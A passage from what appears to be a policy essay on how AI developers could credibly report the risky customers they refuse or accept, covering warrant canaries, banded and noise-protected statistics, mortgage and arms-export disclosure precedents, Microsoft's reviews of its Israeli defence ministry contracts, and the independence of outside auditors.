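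In 2017 Cloudflare stopped serving the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. It kept its statement that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, but added an asterisk and a note about the criticism that followed. In August 2019 it also cut off 8chan, a forum it linked to mass shootings, and that December it withdrew the statement. Cloudflare's *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019) explains that the company could have argued that it didn't drop 8chan because of political pressure. It decided that "parsing specific words" to defend the statement would be wrong, and promised to report any future termination that people might see as political.

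Cloudflare behaved better than it had to, but the public learned nothing new from its canary. Both terminations were already famous, and no gag order stopped the company from discussing them. The statement also stayed up for about two years after the event that put it in doubt. If the Daily Stormer had been an obscure customer, Cloudflare could have kept the statement without an asterisk, and few people would have objected.

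### A sample statement for AI developers

Users have already asked at least one AI company for a traditional warrant canary. A request titled *Warrant Canary*, on the feedback page of the AI service Venice, includes a draft canary written by the AI model DeepSeek, which states that Venice has received no secret subpoenas or gag orders. Venice marked the request "Backlog". Another user posted AI-written objections, including that a government could make Venice keep the canary up while secretly complying.

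People have also used canaries for private agreements. In 2024, several members of an online forum popular with AI safety researchers stated on their profiles that they had not signed any contract whose existence they had to keep secret.

A canary about risky customers would need a category that people care about and can define. Domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons are obvious candidates. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of the two companies signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on these uses. Amodei had just written that Anthropic's contracts with the Department of War had never included either use. Anthropic could turn that statement into a canary by dating it and promising to renew it.

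The simplest version would read "As of this date, no contract in force permits use X." A more careful one might look like this:

> As of 31 December 2026, no contract in force permits anyone to use our models for X. A contract permits X if it names X, or if it allows a wider class of uses that includes X. No such contract has been in force at any time since our last statement, on 30 September 2026. This statement covers our subsidiaries and the companies that resell our models. "X" has the meaning that we published on 1 July 2026. Before signing, I asked the heads of sales, government contracts and security whether they knew of any exception. We will publish the next statement by 10 April 2027.
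>
> [Name], General Counsel

The third sentence is meant to prevent denials like Hacking Team's, which denied "current" business in Sudan but left out an earlier sale. Without that sentence, a developer could supply a customer from January to mid-March and truthfully say at the end of March that it does not supply them.

The definition of "permits" deals with contracts that allow a use without naming it. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on the phrase "all lawful use". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that readers of the blog who studied the relevant law found wide loopholes in the rules on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and found that the Department of War could change many of the rules whenever it liked. A developer with such a contract could say it had never agreed to X, even though the customer was free to do X.

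Resellers matter because a company can only vouch for what it knows. A reader commenting on West's *The FBI, and whether they've been here or not* made this point about library signs. The reader's library shared computer systems with others in the county and got its email through Google, so the FBI could have collected records from either supplier without the library finding out. Similarly, an AI developer whose models are also sold through cloud companies may not know who uses them there. If it cannot vouch for its resellers, it should say so in the statement.

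The sentence about asking colleagues makes it harder for the signatory to plead ignorance. Sayari, a US data company, publishes a canary every quarter with oversight from its lawyers, and its schedule is a good model. But Sayari's *Warrant Canary* (2026) promises only that the statements are true "to the best of our knowledge", so a general counsel who had carefully avoided asking about a contract could honestly sign it.

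A canary like this addresses the more serious gap in a developer's account of its refusals, which is the risky requests it accepted but left out. A single contract for X would make the canary false, and the canary doesn't identify any customer. It cannot show that the developer refused anybody, because a company that nobody had ever asked for X could sign it too.

### If the developer takes the customer and keeps publishing

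The original warrant canary serves a company that wants to reveal something but is under a gag order. Reddit gained nothing by hiding a national security letter from its users, so users had little reason to suspect that it would keep publishing a false statement. An AI developer that has accepted a risky customer is usually free to say so but would prefer not to. It can keep signing the same statement every quarter after it becomes false, and outsiders can't distinguish its canary from an honest one.

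Only a penalty for lying keeps such a developer honest, and the penalty has to be large if the lie is hard to detect. Suppose a developer has signed a forbidden contract and dropping its canary would cost it $20 million in other business. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover the contract, it does better by lying unless the penalty exceeds $400 million. If the chance were 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

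Even a penalty large enough to deter a developer from keeping up a false canary might not prevent the sale. If the contract brings in $100 million in profit and dropping the canary costs $20 million, the developer still comes out $80 million ahead by signing. The penalty would lead it to reveal that it had accepted a risky customer, and the public would have to decide how to respond.

Having a named officer sign the statement may be a better safeguard. A general counsel who learns of a forbidden contract is in much the same position as Reddit. They usually cannot disclose the contract without breaking confidentiality, but they can refuse to sign a false statement. The developer can find someone else willing to sign, but if it has promised to announce every change of signatory, readers will at least see the change. This safeguard fails if the officer is loyal enough to the company to sign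 anyway, or if colleagues hide the contract.

Precise wording also makes a leak more damaging. An employee can leak a contract dated 3 November to show that a particular person signed a false statement dated 31 December. It is much harder to prove that a company has broken a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

### If the developer narrows the definition

A developer can avoid lying by changing what X means. Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* quotes OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". On a natural reading, this would not stop a model from picking out targets for a weapon that other software directs. If a developer's canary had denied any role in autonomous weapons and the developer then adopted OpenAI's wording, the statement would look almost the same but would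 allow much more.

Outsiders can detect a change in a canary's text if somebody has kept the old version, as Canary Watch did until it ended. It is harder to judge whether the change was innocent. Riseup had a good reason to narrow its canary, and an AI developer might have one too, for instance if its definition of surveillance turned out to include spam filters.

One solution is for the developer to announce a new definition at least a quarter in advance and publish statements under both definitions for the next year. If it can sign only the statement that uses the new definition, readers will know that it has a contract the old definition would have ruled out. They will not know who the customer is or what the contract covers, but they will know to ask about it. This would not help if the developer kept the wording and privately reinterpreted it. Publishing examples with the definition,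 such as whether a police force's translation software counts, would leave less room for that.

### If the government orders secrecy

A canary works much as intended when a government secretly orders a developer to provide a service that the canary rules out. The developer may want the public to know about the order but cannot disclose it, so it can let the statement lapse. As with Reddit, it is unsettled whether doing so would break the order. The developer might also have to withdraw more than one statement. According to Just Security, the US government's position is that a company that has received one kind of national security request may not say that it has not received another. If the government took the same view of orders to AI developers, a company with separate canaries for surveillance and weapons might have to withdraw both, and readers would not know which one had become false.

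A developer is more likely to sign a classified contract than to receive an order. It would then have agreed to the secrecy in exchange for payment, so it would have more trouble arguing that the government was forcing it to lie. It may not want to reveal the customer anyway. The officer who signs the canary may also lack the security clearance to know about the contract, and so could sign a false statement in good faith.

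A cautious legal department would probably add an exclusion for classified work. In a canary about domestic surveillance, that would leave out the intelligence agencies, the customers most readers would worry about. Stating the exclusion in the text is still better than leaving it as a private understanding between the developer and its lawyers, especially if it is there from the start. If the developer adds it later, readers will reasonably suspect that it has just signed a classified contract.

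## How much can aggregated figures reveal without exposing anyone?

A warrant canary can only show whether something has happened. *Aggregated disclosure*, publishing totals, rates or ranges instead of individual cases, can also show how often, without naming any customers. But a small total can still reveal who was refused. If a developer reports that it refused one police force in the Baltic states, a journalist who knows which force asked for quotes can identify it. Statisticians have several ways to prevent this, but each removes some of the information an outsider would need to check the developer's claim.

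### Bands, delay, suppression and grouping

A *reporting band* is a range, such as 0–99, that a company publishes in place of an exact count. It hides a single case unless the count is near the edge of the band. Bands reduce the precision of rates more than that of counts. A developer that reports refusing 40–49 requests and accepting 10–19 could have refused between 68% and 83% of the total. If it reported both figures as 0–99, the refusal rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

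A developer can also delay publishing its figures. A banned customer would gain little from learning which evasion tricks the developer was catching eighteen months earlier, but investors and regulators would have to wait just as long.

Statistical offices often suppress small counts, for example by printing "fewer than 5" for anything from 1 to 4. But readers can work out a suppressed count if the total and all the other counts are published. If a developer reports 50 refusals in total and the categories it shows add up to 48, the hidden category contains 2. To prevent this, the developer has to hide a second category, and readers lose a figure that was harmless by itself.

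Grouping merges small categories, short periods or several companies into a larger total. A trade body could report that ten developers together refused 60 surveillance customers. Readers couldn't identify a customer from that total, but they also couldn't tell whether each developer refused six or one refused all 60.

### How US law limits counts of secret requests

The US rules on reporting national security requests combine bands, delay and grouping. Until 2014 the government classified all figures on how many of these requests a company had received. It relaxed this policy after Snowden's leaks, and Congress wrote the new one into law in 2015. *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (U.S. Code, 2019) gives companies under a gag order four formats for reporting national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), some of which demand the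 contents of messages.

| Frequency | Width of band | What the company counts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 1,000 | Letters, FISA orders for contents and other FISA orders, with some further detail | 180 days for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | 500 | Letters, FISA orders for contents and other FISA orders | 180 days for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | 250 | Everything in one total | None |
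| Once a year | 100 | Everything in one total | One year |

A company that wants narrower bands must therefore accept a single total, and it can report in the narrowest band only after a one-year delay. In the two more detailed formats, a company must wait 540 days before it counts the first FISA order about a new product, presumably so that users can't tell how soon the government gained access to it. The four formats were still in the code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* (2026).

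Every band starts at zero, so a company with 99 requests can publish the same figure as a company with one. Twitter wanted to be more precise, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with its exact totals for the second half of 2013. The draft also included narrower ranges that started at 1, such as 1–24 for all requests combined, and Twitter wanted to be free to write "zero" where that was true. The FBI refused, but was willing to let Twitter tell users that the government's requests affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them.

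Twitter sued, but in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) the Ninth Circuit upheld the restriction even under strict scrutiny. Jay Tabb, an FBI official, had argued that exact counts would show foreign adversaries whether the FBI was watching a platform more closely and which platforms were safe to use. If Twitter published such counts, other companies would follow, and adversaries could combine the figures. The judges relied mainly on classified evidence, which Twitter's lawyer could not see even though he had passed a background check. EFF called the ruling "disappointing, dangerous".

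Anthropic's reports show how much the bands conceal. For 2024, Anthropic reported 0–99 national security letters, orders and directives, targeting 0–99 accounts, which could mean it received none at all. The same document gives exact figures for ordinary government requests in the second half of 2025. Anthropic received two demands for the contents of conversations, covering eight accounts, and handed over data in response to both. It received 20 demands for other data, covering 55 accounts, and handed over data in response to seven. Reporting national security requests in a band from the start avoids the kind of signal that Pinterest sent when it switched from "0" to "0–249".

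Tabb's argument applies to some refusals, since a developer that reports zero refusals of would-be bioweapons makers tells them that it hasn't noticed any. The argument is much weaker for acceptances, because when the count is zero there is no customer to protect. A developer that reports counts in bands should therefore give zero its own band, followed by 1–9, 10–49 and so on.

### Adding random noise

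*Differential privacy* hides individual cases by adding random noise to a published figure. Take any two sets of data that differ by a single case. The chance of publishing a given result must be nearly the same for both:

chance of the result with the case ≤ *e*^ε × chance of the result without it

The reverse must also hold. The number ε (epsilon) sets the level of privacy, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. At ε = 1, the two chances can differ by a factor of at most 2.7. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer refused a particular firm can become at most 73% sure from the published figure, even if they already know about every other case.

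The noise added to a count usually comes from a Laplace distribution, in which the chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is *e*^(−ε*t*). At ε = 1 and *t* = 3 that chance is about 5%, so the published count is within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time. For a true count of 1,000, the error will usually be at most 0.3%, but a true count of 3 could appear as anything from 0 to 6. The noise is equally large in both cases because it only has to hide one customer. *PAC to the Future* (2026), a paper on a rival technique, notes that in small datasets the necessary noise can make the information hard or impossible to use.

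An AI developer's large refusal counts are mostly the least important ones. A developer might turn away 1,000 applicants from countries it doesn't serve, and could publish that exact number without exposing anyone. It might also turn away three governments that wanted help tracking dissidents. Publishing the exact count could help someone identify those governments, but a count with random noise added might not show that there were any.

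Noise is even less suitable for acceptances. The claim "we accept no one in category X" depends on the difference between zero customers and one, which differential privacy hides. At ε = 1, an outsider who initially thinks zero and one equally likely can never become more than 73% sure that the number is zero, even if the developer is honest. Raising ε to 5 would let the outsider reach 99%, but it would give a lone customer almost no protection. A developer that wants credit for accepting nobody should publish the exact count.

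The protection also weakens if the developer publishes the same count repeatedly with fresh noise. After 100 releases at ε = 1, the average of the published figures would usually be within 0.3 of the true count. The developer should draw the noise once and reuse the resulting figure.

### Proving that the noise was honest

Adding random noise to published figures gives a dishonest developer an excuse for false ones. Suppose it refused 9 customers and publishes 12. If a former employee reveals the true figure, the developer can blame the noise, which would add 3 or more about 2.5% of the time. It can't prove that the noise was responsible by publishing the amount added, since anyone could then subtract it to get the true figure. Adding separate noise to each cell of a table also stops the rows from adding up to their totals, so a reader who finds a discrepancy can't tell whether it is due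 to an error, a lie or the privacy protection.

Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call the randomness a "convenient smokescreen" for a publisher that wants to bias its statistics. They propose a way to prove that the noise is genuine without revealing it. Applied to a developer's count, it would work like this:

1. The developer secretly chooses a long list of bits, each 0 or 1. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to each one, a short code that fixes the bit without revealing it, and proves that every code hides a 0 or a 1.
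2. The developer and an outside verifier together generate an equally long list of public coin flips. Each commits to a random number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.
3. Wherever the coin shows 1, the developer flips its secret bit.
4. The noise is the number of 1s in the final list. The developer publishes the true count plus the noise, and the verifier uses the codes to check the sum.

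The developer can't choose the noise because it fixed its bits before seeing the coins, and the verifier can't work it out because it never sees those bits. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) divides the randomness in a similar way for cases where each participant adds noise to its own report before sending it. That arrangement might suit developers that report to a trade body they don't fully trust.

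This kind of proof makes the figures less accurate. In Biswas and Cormode's formula, ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ) / *n*), where *n* is the number of bits and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ordinary guarantee fails. If ε is 1 and δ is one in a million, the developer needs about 1,450 bits. After subtracting the average noise, a reader would get within about 37 of the true count 95% of the time, compared with 3 for Laplace noise. That much noise makes this version useless for a count of three, though the formula is cautious and a tighter analysis would probably allow less noise.

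The method also needs a trustworthy list of cases. Biswas and Cormode have the people in the data publish commitments to their own entries, so that the publisher can't secretly omit anyone. A refused customer might agree to do that, but a surveillance firm that the developer had accepted would have no reason to. If the firm was missing from the list, a valid proof about the noise wouldn't reveal it.

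### What mortgage lenders have to publish

American mortgage lenders publish far more about their refusals than any AI developer does. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires them to report the loans they made and the applications that they denied or that applicants withdrew (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau [CFPB], 2023). The 2025 data came from 4,782 institutions, according to the FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators. The NCRC (2026), a fair-lending group, found that lenders received 13.5 million applications that year and denied about 7% of those for home purchases. It also found that lenders cited the applicant's debts relative to income in 42% of denials.

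Each mortgage lender's file is online with one line per application, modified to protect applicants' privacy, according to the CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. Every line has one of eight outcome codes, including denied, withdrawn by the applicant, closed as incomplete, and approved but not accepted by the applicant, according to Bankers Compliance's *HMDA*. Readers can therefore compare a lender's refusals with its acceptances.

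Journalists used these files to look for discrimination. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) found 89 metropolitan areas where lenders were more likely to deny people of colour than White applicants with similar finances. In Chicago, they were 150% more likely to deny Black applicants. Nationally, lenders were 40% to 80% more likely to deny people of colour in 2019, after adjusting for 17 factors, according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*. But the public files omit credit scores, as The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021) acknowledged.

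Researchers at the Federal Reserve had the confidential version, which includes the scores. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) adjusted for credit scores, debts and other risks and found an unexplained gap of only 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 in a similar study of the early 1990s. They argue that even the 2 points overstate discrimination, because lenders can see some risks that the data don't include. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024), which also used data on creditworthiness, found that the gaps shrank but remained meaningful.

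These results conflict less than they seem to. If lenders deny 8% of White applicants, an extra 2 percentage points makes a denial 25% more likely, so some of the difference comes from reporting one result in percentage points and the other in percent. The missing credit scores probably explain much of the rest. The public data were enough to raise the question, but answering it required details that regulators had withheld for privacy. AI developers could similarly publish the outcomes and let approved researchers see the risk assessments in confidence.

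Lenders' stated reasons have been less informative. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*, examined confidential data from 2018 to 2021. Lenders choose from eight standard reasons or write their own under "Other", as they did in 15.5% of denials. More than 28% of those written explanations contained boilerplate wording, such as a statement that the lender doesn't grant credit on the terms requested. Lenders were also more likely to cite debt when denying Black and Latino applicants than when denying White applicants with the same debt-to-income ratio. The researchers could discover this only because the data included the ratio as well as the reason.

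Withdrawals are another weak point. In the same data, 15.0% of Black applicants and 11.6% of White applicants withdrew before the lender decided, and their records lack key facts such as the credit score. A lender that talks a weak applicant into withdrawing avoids recording a denial. The rules are meant to limit this by requiring applicants to withdraw expressly, and The NewsLINK Group, which publishes bankers' magazines, points out that a lender can't infer a withdrawal from silence.

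Some lenders have falsified their data. From 2016 to late 2020, at least hundreds of Bank of America's loan officers didn't ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and recorded that the applicants had declined to answer, according to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2023). For at least three months, these officers reported that 100% of their applicants had declined, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Slaps Bank Of America With $12 Million Penalty*. That pattern is suspicious even without information about any individual applicant. The CFPB fined the bank $12 million and ordered it to record and audit telephone applications. The bureau ended the order in June 2025, after its staff found that the bank had met the terms.

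Honest mistakes are common too. Of the 662 violations that Federal Reserve examiners found in 2024, 253 were of HMDA, according to the Colorado Bankers Association's magazine, and the outcome field was a regular source of errors. If trained bank staff still confuse "withdrawn" with "incomplete" after decades of practice, salespeople at AI companies will do the same unless they have precise definitions.

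### What EU countries report about arms exports

Governments in the European Union publish their refusals to license arms exports. Under a common policy adopted in 2008, they judge applications by eight criteria, including human rights in the destination country, regional peace, and the risk that the buyer will pass the weapons on. For each destination, the EU's annual report gives the number of refusals, the criteria behind them, and the number and value of the licences approved.

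These counts are often small, and the EU publishes them without adding noise. Instead, its report protects those involved by combining the refusals of all member states and not identifying the exporter or the buyer within the destination country. A reader might learn that one or more governments refused two licences for a given country over human rights, while others approved forty. The reader could then ask why standards differ, but couldn't tell which government was stricter.

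The policy also defines a refusal usefully. A government must report one when it blocks an export, or blocks a contract that would otherwise have led to a sale. Depending on national procedure, a negative answer to a formal enquiry about a specific order can also count. This definition excludes vague expressions of interest, which NSO could have counted among its "opportunities", but it also misses informal refusals, such as an official telling a company by telephone not to bother applying.

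### Warning other suppliers in confidence

Besides the public totals, EU governments send one another denial notices that identify the goods, the intended user and the reason for the refusal. Under the 2008 policy, a government considering an "essentially identical" transaction within three years of a refusal had to consult the government that had refused. It could still approve the sale, but it had to notify that government and explain its reasons in detail. Governments had to keep the notices confidential and could not use them for commercial advantage.

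Other export control groups have similar arrangements. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, are expected to consult before they undercut another member's refusal. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, is weaker because its members report undercutting only afterwards, and only in certain cases.

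A denial notice is better evidence of a refusal than a press release. The governments that receive it may hear from the same buyer, so they can sometimes confirm that the buyer exists and still wants the goods. A government that invented refusals would risk having to explain them in a consultation. The notices also make it harder for a refused buyer to switch suppliers, since the buyer can't simply hide the refusal from the next one.

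AI developers would need several things to copy this system:

- a shared definition of an identical request, probably based on the customer and the intended use, since the models differ
- a way to recognise the same customer behind a new subsidiary
- an independent body to hold the notices, so that a rival's sales team can't use them as a list of prospects
- an expiry date, and a way for the customer to correct mistakes, because a false notice could shut a firm out of the whole industry

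Competition law is probably the hardest obstacle. Governments exercise public powers when they decide on export licences, but AI developers are competitors. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbid agreements between companies that restrict competition, and a joint refusal to supply a customer can count as such an agreement. Good intentions may not make the refusal lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could agree not to bid against one another on price because competition would endanger public safety.

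Companies take less legal risk by sharing information than by agreeing on what to do with it. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns, though they mainly had in mind technical data such as malware signatures. A closer precedent is Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, which lets banks warn one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from liability if they follow the rules. But many of the customers an AI developer turns away are not suspected of any crime.

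A cautious scheme would therefore leave prices and contract values out of the notices, and each developer would make its own decisions and record its own reasons. The scheme could not include a promise to follow another developer's refusal, although that promise would do the most to prevent undercutting. Developers could ask the competition authorities to review such a promise in advance, or ask legislators for a narrow exemption for areas such as biological weapons.

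### A specimen table

The public part of the system needs no exemption if each developer publishes its own figures. The table below uses invented numbers to show the outcomes, as of 30 June 2027, of requests that a developer received in 2026. The delay gives slow cases time to finish and makes the figures less useful to anyone trying to evade the rules. The developer published its category definitions before 2026.

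A request counts when an identified organisation has described what it wants to do and asked for access or a price. "Refused" means refused under the published safety rules. "Accepted" means that the request passed the safety review, even if the customer then found the price too high. "Withdrawn" means that the customer withdrew the request in writing before the decision, so silence doesn't count. The value of a refused request is the first-year price that the customer was quoted, or would have been quoted from the standard price list.

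| Category, fixed in advance | Requests received | Refused | Accepted with conditions | Accepted | Withdrawn | Reversed later | Value of refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | 46 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 2 let in, 1 cut off | $50–100 million |
| Choosing targets for weapons | 10–19 | 1–9 | 1 | 0 | 1–9 | 0 | $10–100 million |
| Offensive cyber operations | 118 | 74 | 21 | 9 | 14 | 3 let in, 4 cut off | $10–50 million |
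| Owners in excluded countries | 1,240 | 1,102 | 0 | 3 | 135 | 41 let in, 3 cut off | $100–250 million |

The four outcome columns add up to the number of requests, and a later reversal doesn't change them. In the weapons row, the developer uses bands for requests, refusals and withdrawals, because an exact figure for any of these would help readers work out the others. It gives exact figures for acceptances because they matter most to outsiders and a band of 0–9 would hide whether there were any. An employee who knew of a third surveillance customer accepted without conditions could show that the table was false.

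## What can an outside auditor establish?

An auditor who can read contracts and invoices can check the figures in a developer's published table without relying on an employee to expose a false one. What the auditor can establish depends on which records they may open and who decides that. Microsoft's reviews of one customer, Israel's defence ministry, show how much this matters. In May 2025 the company announced that a review had found no breach of its terms. Four months later, a second review led it to cut off some of the ministry's services.

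### Two reviews of the same customer

In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviews, which covered documents and interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service.

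*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) points out that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report. Microsoft also did not tell the AP whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. It did disclose that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government systems that run on other companies' clouds.

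On 6 August the Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The journalists reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the stored material to plan air strikes. By July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

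Microsoft replied that it had never known of such surveillance. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm.

On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had so far found evidence for "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The storage finding is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, but continued to help protect Israel against cyberattacks.

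Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed. It also announced five measures:

- better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies as projects and political conditions change
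- more guidance for employees on what customers may do
- a new channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

### Why the first review missed it

Microsoft says that neither it nor Covington opened the ministry's files because of customer privacy. They read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith said the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not reach without breaking its promises to customers. Business records can show that a ministry is storing large amounts of data on servers in the Netherlands, but they may not show that the data consists of recorded phone calls.

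The restriction can't be the whole explanation, because Covington worked under it too and still found evidence. Most of the storage records it used presumably already existed in May. The main difference is that by August journalists had named a military unit, a country and a type of data, so the second team knew where to look. Microsoft called the new allegations "additional and precise". The first team had also focused on whether the technology had helped to target or harm people, which is much harder to see in billing records than how much storage a customer uses.

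Some employees may also have kept quiet. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues that the first review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least". One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that some Microsoft staff on the project had served in Unit 8200. The Israeli newspaper Globes later reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters. The office's general manager and several managers responsible for governance left, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

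Microsoft has not confirmed this account. It declined to comment to Globes on the reported investigation, according to JNS, a news agency, and did not mention the departures in its closing summary. But an employee with an Israeli clearance may not be free to tell an American lawyer what a military customer is doing, and Microsoft's decision to re-examine security clearances suggests that it saw a problem of this kind.

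AI developers can often see more of what their customers do than Microsoft could. Many already screen prompts automatically for signs of abuse, so they may be able to tell from their own records what a customer is using the model for. They can't see this when a customer runs the model on its own servers or on a classified network. An auditor should therefore report how much of the developer's business, measured by revenue or computing power, the developer was able to monitor. A finding of no violations means much less if the developer could monitor 40% of its business than if it could monitor 95%.

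### What Microsoft published and what its critics wanted

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, called for the full report of the first review after the May 2025 statement. A year later, five organisations including EFF, Amnesty International and Access Now wrote to Microsoft about the second review. They asked it to publish its findings, suspend business linked to serious human rights abuses and adopt safeguards against further harm. EFF praised Microsoft for acting at all, but objected that it had not explained exactly which services it had suspended. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National.

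The closing summary did little to meet the critics' demand to see the findings. When Microsoft hired Covington, it promised to share the facts the review established. Ten months later, it described Covington's evidence in two sentences, which added almost nothing to Smith's September message. It did not say which parts of the Guardian's report the evidence supported. Microsoft also wrote the summary itself, so readers have only the client's account of what the law firm found.

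Microsoft had a serious reason for not reading the ministry's files. Hospitals and banks would hesitate to use a cloud provider that read its customers' data whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But this doesn't explain why Microsoft published so little of what Covington found in Microsoft's own records. The company could have listed the services it disabled and the dates without revealing what the ministry had stored.

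Despite these gaps, outsiders have good reason to believe that Microsoft cut the service off. The leaked documents and Microsoft's own statements show that the customer was real. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, and The Decoder reports that the Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 had planned to use Amazon Web Services. If those reports are right, they support the claim that Microsoft refused the service but weaken any claim that the refusal stopped the surveillance.

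Microsoft made another claim about refusals that has much less support. It said that in the weeks after the October 2023 attack, it gave Israel emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and denying others. It has not published how many requests it denied or what those requests were for, and it did not give the AP further details when asked. An auditor could check this claim by reading the requests and Microsoft's replies.

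### Who pays the reviewer and who sets the scope

Microsoft chose Covington and defined what it should investigate. Law firms are good at this work because they have experience with internal investigations and interviewing staff. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that attorney-client privilege also protects law firms' findings in many jurisdictions. Privilege may make a company more willing to hand over embarrassing documents, but the company can also use it to keep the conclusions private.

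The table compares a hired law firm with three alternatives. It describes typical arrangements, which vary with the contract and the country.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What it may read | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired law firm | The developer | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Usually nothing without the developer's consent |
| Accounting firm giving assurance | The developer | The developer chooses the claims and often the criteria, while professional standards govern the work | Records needed to test the claims | A signed opinion, with reservations if evidence was missing |
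| Regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The law and the regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Findings and penalties, without protected secrets |
| Standing independent body | All developers through a levy, or an endowment | The body, under its charter | Whatever developers agreed to when they joined | Its own reports, under rules fixed in advance |

If a client withholds important evidence, an accounting firm can say so in its published opinion, which a hired law firm usually cannot do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI auditors go further and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage a developer from withholding the files of its most sensitive customers.

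The main weakness of an outside audit is that the auditor depends on fees from the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below that limit. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor still hopes to be hired again the next year. FTI Consulting, whose audit of X was unusually critical, did not get the next year's contract.

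A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for business and can demand documents. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, so they favour private auditors under public supervision. A regulator also has a conflict of interest when its own government is the risky customer. An American agency would be poorly placed to judge whether Anthropic had been right to refuse the Pentagon, and might not be allowed to publish what it found.

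No permanent body yet audits which customers AI developers accept. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit that would oversee the auditors instead of auditing developers itself. Their model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron scandal, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish bad work. However, even an independent auditor may keep its findings secret. Homewood and colleagues point out that the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, reviews power stations but keeps the results confidential. A station can announce that it has been reviewed, but the public learns very little about its safety from that.

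### Proposals for auditing AI companies

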